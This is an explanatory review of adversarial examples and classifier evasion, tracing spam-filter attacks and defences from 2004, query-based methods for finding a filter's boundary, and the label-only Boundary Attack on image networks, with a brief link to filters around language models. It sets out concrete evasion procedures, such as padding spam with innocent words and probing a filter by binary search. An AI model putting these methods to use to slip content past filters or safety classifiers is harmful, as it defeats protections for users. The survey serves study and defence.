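# Adversarial examples and adaptive classifiers: how inputs near the decision boundary fool a classifier, and what repeated retraining changes

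## Decision boundaries and inputs chosen to cross them

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and an image classifier might name the animal in a photograph. Programmers usually build a modern classifier by having a computer adjust the numbers in its rule until the rule fits a large collection of examples with known answers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make the classifier get it wrong, often by slightly changing an ordinary input. Researchers studied such inputs against spam filters as early as 2004. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when experiments showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make neural networks (learned functions built from many layers of simple units) misname the object in a picture. The same problem now affects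 the filters that companies place around language models.

The attacker looks for such inputs, and the defender trains and runs the classifier. Much of the research treats each side as moving only once, but spammers and the people who run spam filters keep responding to each other. It is far from obvious whether repeated attack and retraining should settle down, cycle, or keep producing new failures.

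### Scores, thresholds and random tests

A typical classifier with two classes computes a number from the input, called the score, and compares it with a threshold. A spam filter, for example, labels a message "spam" if its score falls on one side of the threshold and "legitimate" if it falls on the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold exactly. A classifier with more than two classes usually computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, so the boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which those classes tie for the highest score.

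Training sets the numbers used to compute the classifier's score. The defender gathers examples at random from some source and adjusts those numbers to make the average loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is, small. The defender then measures accuracy, the share of answers that are right, on fresh examples from the same source. In *Lecture 11*, notes from an MIT course, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out that this procedure doesn't account for an adversary, so its failure against one should not be surprising. An attacker leaves the classifier's numbers alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large.

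High accuracy on random inputs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on inputs an attacker chooses. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Such a system is practically perfect for users who encounter inputs at random. But an attacker needs only one failing input, and if there is a way to search for it, its rarity offers no protection.

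### An example with two features

Suppose a spam filter measures two features of a message, such as how much of the text is about money (*a*) and how much is in capital letters (*b*). It computes the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 10 and flags the message as spam when the score is above zero. The decision boundary is the line 3*a* + 4*b* = 10. A spam message at (4, 2) scores 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, so the filter correctly flags it.

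The spammer wants to get this message through while changing it as little as possible. Raising *a* by one adds 3 to the score and raising *b* by one adds 4. The pair (3, 4) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes, and it points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Moving in the opposite direction lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance, so removing a score of 10 takes 10/5 = 2 units. The move ends on the boundary at (2.8, 0.4), where 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0, and the filter passes the message if the spammer goes slightly further. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) states that for any linear score, the distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the gradient, and the shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle.

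That calculation used straight-line distance, or L2. Another common measure is L-infinity, the largest change to any single feature. If the spammer may lower both features by up to *t*, the score can fall by 3*t* + 4*t* = 7*t*, so *t* = 10/7, about 1.43, is enough. This move ends near (2.57, 0.57). Its straight-line length is 2.02, slightly more than the earlier move's 2, but the earlier move changes *b* by 1.6, which would exceed an L-infinity limit of 1.5.

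The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. With a budget of 1.5, the message at (4, 2) is safe under L2 distance but unsafe under L-infinity, so a claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies both the distance and the size of the budget. For images, an L-infinity budget caps the change to each pixel. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of the field, gives 8/255 of the brightness range as an example.

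The direction of a change matters as much as its size. A change of length 2.5 is larger than the spammer needs, but in a random direction it would cross the line only about one time in five. The difference is greater with images. Random noise rarely fools a network, according to the experiments that Mądry and colleagues review, but calculated noise fools it easily.

A neural network has a curved boundary and a gradient that differs from one input to the next, so the division above gives only an estimate. The attacker has to correct it by moving the input and calculating again. Even with a curved boundary, the smallest change that alters the answer ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) checks the changes found by the DeepFool algorithm for this property and shows that many lack it. Those changes fool the network, but a shorter change exists. Distances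 measured by attack are therefore best read as upper limits on the true distance.

### Two kinds of error, and robust accuracy

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter flags, and a false negative is spam that it lets through. Spammers care about false negatives, and so do malware writers, who gain when a detector passes a malicious program as harmless but not when it flags a harmless one.

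A defender can always increase the distance between spam messages and the boundary by accepting more false positives. Suppose the filter flagged everything with 3*a* + 4*b* above 5 instead of 10. The message at (4, 2) would lie 3 units from the boundary instead of 2, but every legitimate message between the old and new lines would go to the spam folder. A robustness measure that ignores false positives would give a high score to a filter that blocks all mail.

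Robust accuracy, the usual remedy, is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is normally reported beside ordinary accuracy. In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Robust accuracy depends on which attacks have been tried. The second-place entry had scored 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard attacks, higher than the leader, until a different attack reduced its score to 73.10%. A new attack can only lower the figure, and computing the true worst case is usually infeasible.

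Some researchers report the average distance to the nearest misclassified input, which avoids fixing a budget in advance. Others plot accuracy against attack strength. In their 2018 survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli sketch such curves for two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate when nobody attacks, but its accuracy falls faster as attacks grow stronger, so a defender who expects attacks might sensibly choose the other.

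### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model is a statement of these three things, and without one it is impossible to say whether a defence has failed.

An attacker may want a classifier to make any error or one particular error. The second goal, called a targeted attack, is harder to achieve, just as getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign is harder than getting it classified as anything other than a stop sign.

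An attacker's knowledge of the classifier ranges between two extremes. With white-box access, the attacker knows the classifier's internals and can compute its gradient directly, as the spammer did above. With query access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers, which may include a score or just the chosen class. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, regards query-access attacks as more practical and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should plan for the worst case anyway. They apply a principle that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, which is to assume the enemy knows the method and to keep secret only something easy to replace, like a key. Even an attacker with query access knows something about the system. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking a malware detector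 knows what it is for, and so has a fair idea of the data it learned from.

The limit on what an attacker may change is often a perturbation budget, but it can take other forms. A malware author, for example, can rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage. These are all attacks on a trained classifier, which NIST calls evasion. NIST distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data the classifier learns from.

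### One move each, or many

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add a question that threat models often leave out: "Who goes first and is the game repeated?" The answer can decide who wins, because moving second can give a side the advantage. If a spammer commits to a way of disguising messages without reference to the filter, the messages follow a fixed pattern, and a defender who can collect samples can train a new filter to catch them. If the filter comes first and the spammer calculates each disguise from it, the defender has no fixed pattern to learn, because a new filter would lead to new disguises.

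It helps to keep three situations apart:

- **A one-shot contest.** Attacker and defender each move once, and the analysis stops there.
- **An adapting attacker against a fixed defence.** The defender commits to a classifier, and the attacker studies it for as long as necessary and tries whatever seems promising.
- **Repeated rounds.** A round is one attack on the current classifier followed by one retraining or update. Both sides adapt, and the next attack meets a different classifier.

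The history of image spam, which Biggio and Roli recount, belongs under the last heading. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside pictures to hide it from filters that read only text. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures to defeat that software, and defenders trained classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam declined after that, but spammers moved on to other tricks. Any of these filters would have looked promising in a test on the previous month's spam, because spammers had not yet adapted to it.

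The word "adaptive" is confusing because researchers apply it to both attacks and classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. The defence stays fixed during such an attack. An adaptive classifier is one that the defender retrains or updates in response to attacks. A paper can therefore report thorough adaptive attacks without studying repeated rounds of attack and retraining. An adaptive classifier may also never have faced an adaptive attack, if its defender retrained it only on old attacks that weren't designed against it.

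### Errors that need no small change

Most experimental papers assume that the attacker starts from a given input and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attackers face this limit. They sort attacks by what the attacker is allowed to submit, and look for a plausible example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | A case that fits |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | None that they found convincing |
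| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that has to pass a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that relies on face recognition |

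Documented attacks have used methods that don't require gradients. NIST describes a man who, according to US prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud. It also cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images.

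The small-change setting is still a useful test because success and failure are easy to measure. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, but think it almost certain that a classifier that fails there will also fail under more realistic conditions. Passing is much less informative, because a classifier that withstands every change of 8/255 per pixel may still be fooled by a wig. Rando and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their review, call even this narrow problem largely unsolved after a decade of work. With language models, the limit on change mostly disappears. Researchers keep changes to a picture of a cat small because the altered picture is interesting only if it still shows a cat. But a developer who wants a model never to give out certain instructions wants that to hold for every possible request, however strange.

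## 2004: the spam filter and the spammer each make one move

Fawcett recounts in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that early spam had predictable subject lines, such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which simple filters could look for. Spammers changed the wording. In August 2002, the programmer Paul Graham proposed in *A Plan for Spam* to score the words of a message by how often they had appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail. His filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) observed that spammers could get past such a filter only by using fewer words that suggest spam or adding more words that suggest legitimate mail. Spammers were already trying both.

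Spammers disguised incriminating words by writing "v.ia.g.ra" or by splitting a word with formatting code that readers never see. Programmers then made filters strip out the stray punctuation and code and count it as further evidence of spam. Spammers also added innocent words in white on a white background, so that readers saw only the sales pitch. John Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% used some kind of trick. He advised updating filters at least once a day, and much of this updating was manual.

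In January 2004, at the MIT Spam Conference, Graham-Cumming described a way to find good words to add to spam. Filters seemed to be in good shape at the time. *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004), presented at the same conference, treated 99.9% as the level to beat. Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of copies past POPFile, a free filter. He then put a remote image in each message to detect when someone opened it, and trained a second filter on the words that had got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that worked. He considered the attack impractical, and a user could stop it by switching off remote images.

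### What each side gains and pays

Later that year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the contest as a mathematical game in *Adversarial Classification*, hoping to replace some of the manual repair with calculation. The defender starts with a filter trained on mail that nobody has tampered with, and each side then makes one move. The spammer studies the filter and disguises each spam message, but cannot alter legitimate mail. The defender then replaces the filter with one that accounts for the disguise.

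In their experiments, the defender gains 1 for every message the filter classifies correctly, loses 1 for every spam message it lets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for every legitimate message it flags. This imbalance is realistic because, as Fawcett points out, a missed spam message is a slight irritation, but a deleted legitimate message may be important. The general version of the game also penalizes the defender for measuring each feature. That matters in fields like counter-terrorism, where gathering information takes people and equipment, but reading the words of an email takes almost no effort, so the experiments don't test this penalty.

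The spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and nothing for one that doesn't, and pays for every change. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words, which cost 1 each. A disguise is worth making only if it costs less than the message earns, so the perturbation budget here is about 20 words.

### How the filter adds up the evidence

The filter uses naive Bayes, a method that estimates the probability of spam by treating each word as a separate piece of evidence. It is "naive" because it assumes that, within spam and within legitimate mail, the presence of one word has no bearing on the presence of another. The assumption is false, but it lets the filter compute its score by simple addition:

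score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term compares how common the two kinds of mail are. Each later term, the log-odds of a word, compares how often the word occurs in each kind. Absent words also contribute terms, but these are tiny for rare words. A word five times as common in legitimate mail as in spam lowers the score by about 1.6, the natural logarithm of 5, wherever it appears. Graham-Cumming identified this as the general weakness of such filters in a 2004 mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*.

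The payoffs determine the threshold. Flagging a spam message gives the defender 1 instead of −1, a gain of 2. If the penalty is 10, flagging a legitimate message gives −10 instead of 1, a loss of 11. Flagging therefore has the higher expected payoff only when the message is more than 11/2 = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate, so the threshold for the score is log 5.5, or about 1.7. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds must exceed about 500 to 1. Dalvi and colleagues call the difference between the score and the threshold the gap. A message with a positive gap goes to the spam folder, so the spammer has to bring the gap down to zero or below.

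### The cheapest disguise

In an invented example, a spam message has a gap of 3, and the most innocent words available would lower its score by 1.6, 1.2 and 0.7. The first two lower it by only 2.8, so the spammer needs all three, which lower it by 3.5 and leave the message 0.5 below the threshold. The disguise costs the spammer 3, less than the 20 the message earns.

When every added word counts equally, the spammer can keep the total lowest by adding the most innocent words first. That rule can fail when some words count more than others. Suppose the gap is only 1.8, the spammer wants to add as few letters as possible, and the three words have nine, four and three letters. Starting with the most innocent word, which has nine letters, means adding at least 12 letters in total. The other two words together contribute 1.9, which is enough to close the gap, and they have only seven letters.

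To cover all such cases, Dalvi and colleagues write the spammer's task as an integer program, a problem of finding the cheapest combination of whole-number choices that satisfies some condition:

minimise Σ *W*(*i*, *v*) · *d*(*i*, *v*), subject to Σ *G*(*i*, *v*) · *d*(*i*, *v*) ≥ gap

Here *d*(*i*, *v*) is 1 if the spammer changes feature *i* to the value *v* and 0 otherwise, *W* is the cost of that change, and *G* is how much the change lowers the score. Each feature can take at most one new value. The spammer solves the problem for each flagged message, then makes the changes if their total cost is less than 20 and leaves the message alone otherwise.

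Finding the exact answer can take impractically long in the worst case, because the task contains the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem about filling a bag with valuable items under a weight limit. Rounding each *G* to a whole number of small steps makes the task manageable, because a computer can then build a table of the smallest change that lowers the score by one step, two steps and so on. In the experiments this took about half a second per message when the size of a change was counted in letters, and under five milliseconds when every word counted equally.

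This is the same search as in the earlier two-feature example, except that each changed word adds a penalty, and the total penalty replaces straight-line distance. The spammer therefore changes only the few words that lower the score most, rather than changing every feature a little.

### The defender's reply

A defender who knows the spammer's prices can run the same calculation. Legitimate mail has not changed, so the only estimate that needs correcting is how often spam produces a given message. For a message *m* that arrives, Dalvi and colleagues add up the probabilities of every spam message that the spammer would have turned into *m*:

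P_new(*m* | spam) = Σ P(*s* | spam), over every spam message *s* that the spammer would send as *m*

The sum includes the message *m* itself only if the spammer would have sent it unaltered, either because the old filter already let it through or because no disguise would have been worth making.

Suppose each of the three added words appears in 1% of spam. Under the naive Bayes assumption, a spam message containing all three is nearly a million (99³) times less likely than the same message without them. Plain naive Bayes uses this smaller probability and passes the message. The corrected estimate adds the probability of the undisguised original, so it is nearly a million times larger, and the score rises from 0.5 below the threshold to about 13 above it.

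Checking every possible original would take far too long, but the defender can test changes one at a time. A spammer trying to add as few words as possible stops once the message passes the filter, so removing any one of the added words must bring it back above the threshold. In the illustration, removing even the weakest word raises the gap from −0.5 to 0.2. Dalvi and colleagues found that counting only the originals that differ by a single change worked well in practice. A legitimate message far below the threshold stays there whichever word the defender removes, so the correction does not affect it.

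### Results on a linguistics mailing list

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list had received. They used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the collection into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. With a penalty of 10 for a false positive, the errors were as follows.

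| What the spammer did | Plain naive Bayes: spam missed | Plain naive Bayes: false positives | Corrected filter: spam missed | Corrected filter: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Added words at a fixed price | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, paying by the letter | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

When the spammer added words to its messages, the plain filter missed all the spam and still flagged two legitimate messages, which is worse than having no filter. The corrected filter missed 93 spam messages, one fewer than the plain filter had missed on unaltered mail. The plain filter's average payoff, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.93 to 0.66, while the corrected filter scored 0.94.

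Both extremes, 481 and 93, reflect the advantage of moving last.

The correction worked less well against synonyms. Here the spammer could not add words, only replace a word with one that WordNet, a database of English word meanings, lists as a synonym. Disguising a message this way is harder, so the plain filter still caught 73 of the 481 spam messages and missed 408. The corrected filter missed 164, about a third. A heavier penalty for false positives made every filter less likely to mark mail as spam. With a penalty of 1,000, the corrected filter missed 164 messages after the spammer added words and 229 after synonym changes, while the plain filter missed 165 when the spammer changed nothing.

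A second collection, with 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones, gave similar results. Spam made up more than half of this collection, so the attack did more damage, and the plain filter's average payoff fell below zero. The corrected filter still caught a large share of the spam.

### What each side has to know

These results assume that each side knows everything about the other. The spammer knows the probability the filter attaches to every word, and the defender knows the spammer's prices and profits. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, call this assumption unrealistic for security problems, where opponents hide such information. Dalvi and colleagues concede that it is unlikely to hold in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, drop the assumption and study attackers who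 must learn about the filter by testing it.

Graham had argued that the most innocent words, such as the names of a person's friends or the jargon of their job, differ for every recipient and that spammers cannot know them. Ling-Spam makes the spammer's task look easier than this, since all its legitimate mail comes from one list on one subject. In 2004, Wittel and Wu tested how well guessed words would fool two real filters in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They took one short spam message and made 1,000 versions of it for each number of added words. CRM114 caught every version. When they added 100 common English words, SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and was unsure about the rest. With 100 random dictionary words, it passed none but was unsure about 978. Graham-Cumming notes the criticism that the test messages had minimal headers, while most such filters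 rely heavily on header information.

A spammer could also tailor guesses to the recipient. Graham-Cumming looked up the uncommon words that appeared near his own email address online, and his filter associated about 40% of them only with legitimate mail. The loss of all 481 messages is best read as the worst case. A spammer with a list of common words would have come close to it against some real filters but not others.

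The defender also assumes that the spammer believes the filter is still plain naive Bayes. The correction is right for a spammer who uses the easiest disguise that fools the old filter, but it can be badly wrong for one who does anything else.

Suppose the spammer in the illustration adds two more words worth 0.6 each. The message is now 1.7 below the threshold, and removing any single word no longer raises it back above, so the correction finds no possible original and the message gets through. The spammer has now added five words out of a possible 20.

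The spammer might do even better by sending spam undisguised. Dalvi and colleagues observe that the spammer's manipulations can reduce false positives, because a rational spammer seldom sends obvious spam unaltered. A message that looks like undisguised spam is therefore more likely to be legitimate, and the corrected filter passes it. But by the same formula it would also pass real undisguised spam, whenever a disguise would have been worthwhile for the spammer. In the added-words test on Ling-Spam, a disguise was worthwhile for every message that the plain filter would have caught. A spammer who learned of the correction could have gone back to sending undisguised spam and got nearly all of it through.

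### When both sides keep moving

Game theorists would usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues judged this impractical to compute. A filter that checks for only five words can distinguish 32 messages, which can be sorted into two classes in more than four billion ways, and a real filter checks for far more words. They proved that an equilibrium exists in one special case, where each change either carries a penalty of one unit or is forbidden, but left open the general conditions under which the contest settles. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, later examined whether the contest has to be never-ending.

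Dalvi and colleagues did simulate a simplified series of rounds in which the spammer could only add words. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the defender's current filter on that filter's classifications, then found the fewest added words that would get spam past the copy. The defender corrected for those additions as before. Using copies kept the calculation manageable, and they performed almost as well as the filters they imitated. The corrected filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, by the widest margin when the penalty for false positives was 1,000. With that penalty, however, the defender's average payoff alternated between two values for as long as the simulation ran.

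The cause was the changing reputation of the added words. Suppose a word appears in 8% of legitimate mail and 0.4% of spam, so that adding it lowers the score by 3, the logarithm of 20. The spammer puts it into 80% of spam. The next filter learns from this mail that the word is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate messages, and it now raises the score by 2.3. The spammer drops the word and uses others. In the following round it is back to 0.4% of spam, the newest filter learns that it is a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammer picks it up again. (These percentages are invented, but the mechanism is the one that Dalvi and colleagues found.)

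The cycle depends on how much old mail the defender discards. Each new filter in the simulation learned only from the latest round's mail. Dalvi and colleagues did not test a filter that also learned from the previous round's mail. With both rounds, the word in this example would have appeared in about 40% of the spam, five times its rate in legitimate mail, and would still have counted as evidence of spam after the spammer stopped using it.

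Keeping old word counts can also harm a filter, as Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) showed in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, so a spammer could outweigh everything else in a message by repeating a word that was only slightly more common in legitimate mail than in spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming added the word "one" 1,000 times to a spam message that POPFile had caught, and POPFile let it through. If a user then marked the message as spam, POPFile would add 1,000 to the spam count for "one". Because POPFile kept its old counts, it would continue to treat "one" as a sign of spam even after the spammer stopped using it.

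In that case, the harm falls on people who send ordinary mail. Guillion and Graham-Cumming padded three spam messages with "thanks", "next" and "end". After POPFile let them through, they corrected its mistakes, as a conscientious user would. POPFile then began to flag a genuine email in which the sender said thanks and promised to look at something next week. Dalvi and colleagues had excluded this harm by assuming that the spammer has no influence over the training data, but the spammer gains some when a filter learns from disguised spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggest limiting how many times a word can count within one message, or ignoring common words altogether, though ignoring them would also deprive the filter of any useful evidence they carry.

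## From 2005: finding the boundary from the classifier's answers

The spammer in the 2004 game knew the probability that the filter assigned to every word. Real spammers don't know these probabilities, but they can open an account with an email provider, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how many of these tests, or queries, a spammer would need to find a way past the filter that changes the message only a little.

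### A cheap disguise in a reasonable number of queries

Lowd and Meek give the attacker one input that the classifier rejects, one that it accepts, and a price for every change. For a spammer, the ideal message *s* is the one that makes the best sales pitch, and the cost of sending some other message *x* is

cost(*x*) = Σ *a*(*i*) · |*x*(*i*) − *s*(*i*)|

where *a*(*i*) is the price of changing feature *i* by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, would probably cost more than removing most other words.

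The attacker succeeds by finding one accepted input whose cost is at most *k* times the minimum, using polynomially many queries, and doesn't need to map the whole boundary. The number of queries may grow like a fixed power of the number of features, but not exponentially. A filter that checks for 1,000 words can distinguish 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages, which is too many to try, but if the number of queries grows as the square of the number of words, the attacker needs only about a million.

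The attacker must know which features the classifier measures and be able to produce an input with any combination of values for those features. Lowd and Meek call this an idealization.

### Measuring a linear classifier

The filter from the two-feature example flags a message when 3*a* + 4*b* − 10 is above zero, but here the spammer knows none of those numbers. The filter rejects a message at (4, 2) and accepts one at (1, 1).

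The spammer changes the rejected message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the filter accepts it. Lowering *a* to 1 gives (1, 2), which the filter still rejects. Then lowering *b* to 1 gives (1, 1), which it accepts. So the boundary must pass between these last two messages, and a higher *b* must count as evidence of spam. This procedure takes at most one query per feature.

The spammer then uses binary search to locate the flip more precisely. The filter accepts a message with *b* = 1.5, halfway between the two messages, so the flip lies between 1.5 and 2. Each further query halves the interval. Twenty queries are enough to locate the flip, at *b* = 1.75, to within a millionth.

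The spammer can now use *b* to measure the other feature, *a*. Lowering *b* by one unit from the flip gives (1, 0.75). From there the spammer does a line search on *a*, raising it in growing steps until the filter rejects the message, then halving as before to find the flip. The flip comes at *a* = 2.33, a rise of 1.33, so one unit of *b* counts as much as 1.33 units of *a*. The weight of *a* is therefore three quarters of the weight of *b*, which matches the filter's actual weights. With more features, the spammer repeats the line search for each one. The spammer still doesn't know the weights themselves, but only their ratios matter, because multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same number leaves the boundary where it is.

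The cheapest disguise changes a single feature, the one that lowers the score most for its price. Suppose changing *b* costs 2 per unit and changing *a* costs 1. Each unit of cost then lowers the score by 3 if the spammer spends it on *a*, but only by 2 if the spammer spends it on *b*. The spammer goes back to the ideal message at (4, 2) and lowers *a* alone until the filter accepts the message, at about (0.67, 2). (With straight-line distance the best move changed both features, because that measure penalizes one large change more than two moderate ones.)

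Each search has finite precision, so its result can be slightly worse than optimal. Lowd and Meek prove that for any linear classifier with continuous features and any ε > 0, polynomially many queries are enough to find an accepted input whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum.

### Words that are either present or absent

Binary search doesn't work on a spam filter that only checks whether each word is present, since a message can't contain half a word. Lowd and Meek show that even finding out whether a given word matters can be intractable. A word with a tiny weight changes the answer only when the other words bring the score almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination is as hard as subset sum, a standard hard problem about choosing numbers that add up to an exact total.

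The spammer doesn't need to know every weight. The spammer starts with the accepted message and treats it as a heavily altered version of the ideal spam, then repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with a single different one, whenever the filter would still accept the result, until neither step works.

Lowd and Meek prove that the final disguise needs at most twice as many changes as the best one, provided every change is equally undesirable to the spammer. Suppose the spammer has seven changes left but three others would have been enough. The best of those three must supply at least a third of the required drop in score. None of the seven is unnecessary, so any six of them fall short of the required drop. If those six are divided into three pairs, at least one pair must supply less than a third. Replacing that pair with the best of the three other changes would work, so the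 spammer wouldn't have stopped yet.

### A simulated attack on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights, but the weights are set jointly. The simulated spammer could add or remove words from one of three lists, and each word added or removed counted as 1. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list, each time starting from a different pair of messages.

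| Filter | Words the spammer could use | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the optimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
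| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

No disguise changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words needed, well within the guaranteed limit of twice the minimum. The maximum-entropy filter was easier to fool because it gave large weights to more words, so each change had more effect. Against naive Bayes, the largest disguise changed 761 words, and the longest search took 6.5 million queries.

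These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy that failed at the start. In those runs, the spammer replaced all the words in the body of the rejected message with those of the accepted one, but the classifier's answer never changed because it depended on something outside the body, such as the subject line. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could change the subject line too, or try another pair of messages.

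A quarter of a million test emails is a lot, but Lowd and Meek suggest sending them in parallel in a poster about the work. Using a short list of common words cuts the number by a factor of ten but makes the disguise about 50% longer. The filters were also unusually strict. They flagged 10% of legitimate mail, although some of that was due to inconsistent labels. A provider that flagged less mail would be easier to fool.

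However, the simulated filters never changed. If a provider updated its filter daily, as Graham-Cumming advised, the boundary could move while a spammer was still making several days' worth of queries. Lowd and Meek leave this as an open question: "Will the knowledge to defeat a classifier today be of any use tomorrow?"

### Classifiers with one convex side

Many classifiers have curved boundaries. An intrusion detector, for example, might accept all network traffic within some distance of normal traffic and reject everything else. The accepted region is then a ball, which is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the analysis to every classifier that has a convex region on at least one side of its boundary. Linear classifiers are a special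 case in which both sides are convex.

Nelson and colleagues show that the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct a curved boundary, which can be very hard. Suppose the rejected side is convex. With two features and the same kind of cost as before, all the inputs that cost at most *C* form a diamond around the attacker's ideal input. With *D* features, the diamond has 2*D* corners, and each corner changes only one feature. If the classifier rejects every corner, it must also reject everything between them, so no disguise costs *C* or less. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has found a disguise that costs *C*. The attacker can therefore run a binary search on *C*.

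With 1,000 features and 16 halvings of the search range, testing every corner each time takes up to 32,000 queries. A refined version, which runs several halvings along one direction before it checks the others, needs at most about 18,000. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features. The refined search needs fewer queries than the 2005 method even on linear classifiers, because it doesn't measure weights the attacker doesn't need.

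The intrusion detector is harder to evade because the set of inputs it accepts is convex. The smallest change that disguises an attack may lie anywhere on the surface of the diamond, so knowing that the corners are rejected helps little. Nelson and colleagues solve this case with random walks inside the accepted region, which take on the order of *D*⁵ queries. That number is polynomial in *D*, but with 1,000 features it is 10¹⁵, far more than anyone could send. An attack that is "efficient" in this sense may therefore cost a few dollars or be impossible to carry out.

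### Image networks that reveal only a label

In a neural network, usually neither side of the boundary is convex, so these guarantees don't apply. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues note in *Classifier Evasion* that an irregularly shaped region can have many points that require less change to the input than any nearby point, but not the least overall, and a step-by-step search can get stuck at any of them. Images also have far more features than most spam filters use. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers.

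By 2017, researchers could reliably fool image networks with small changes, but their best methods needed gradients or at least scores. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the label. It begins with an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original picture while keeping the wrong label. Each step has two parts:

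1. A random move sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same.
2. A small move towards the original.

If the network now gives the right label, the attacker discards the step and tries another. The attacker sets the step size by how often steps succeed. When the sideways moves are short enough for the boundary to look flat, about half of them should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attacker shortens the moves.

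On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but it needed 1.2 million queries per image on average. DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. At $1.50 per thousand queries, a typical price for a commercial service, the Boundary Attack would cost $1,800 per image. Most of the queries go into shrinking a change that people can already barely see. In one example, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only a cat in the picture, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

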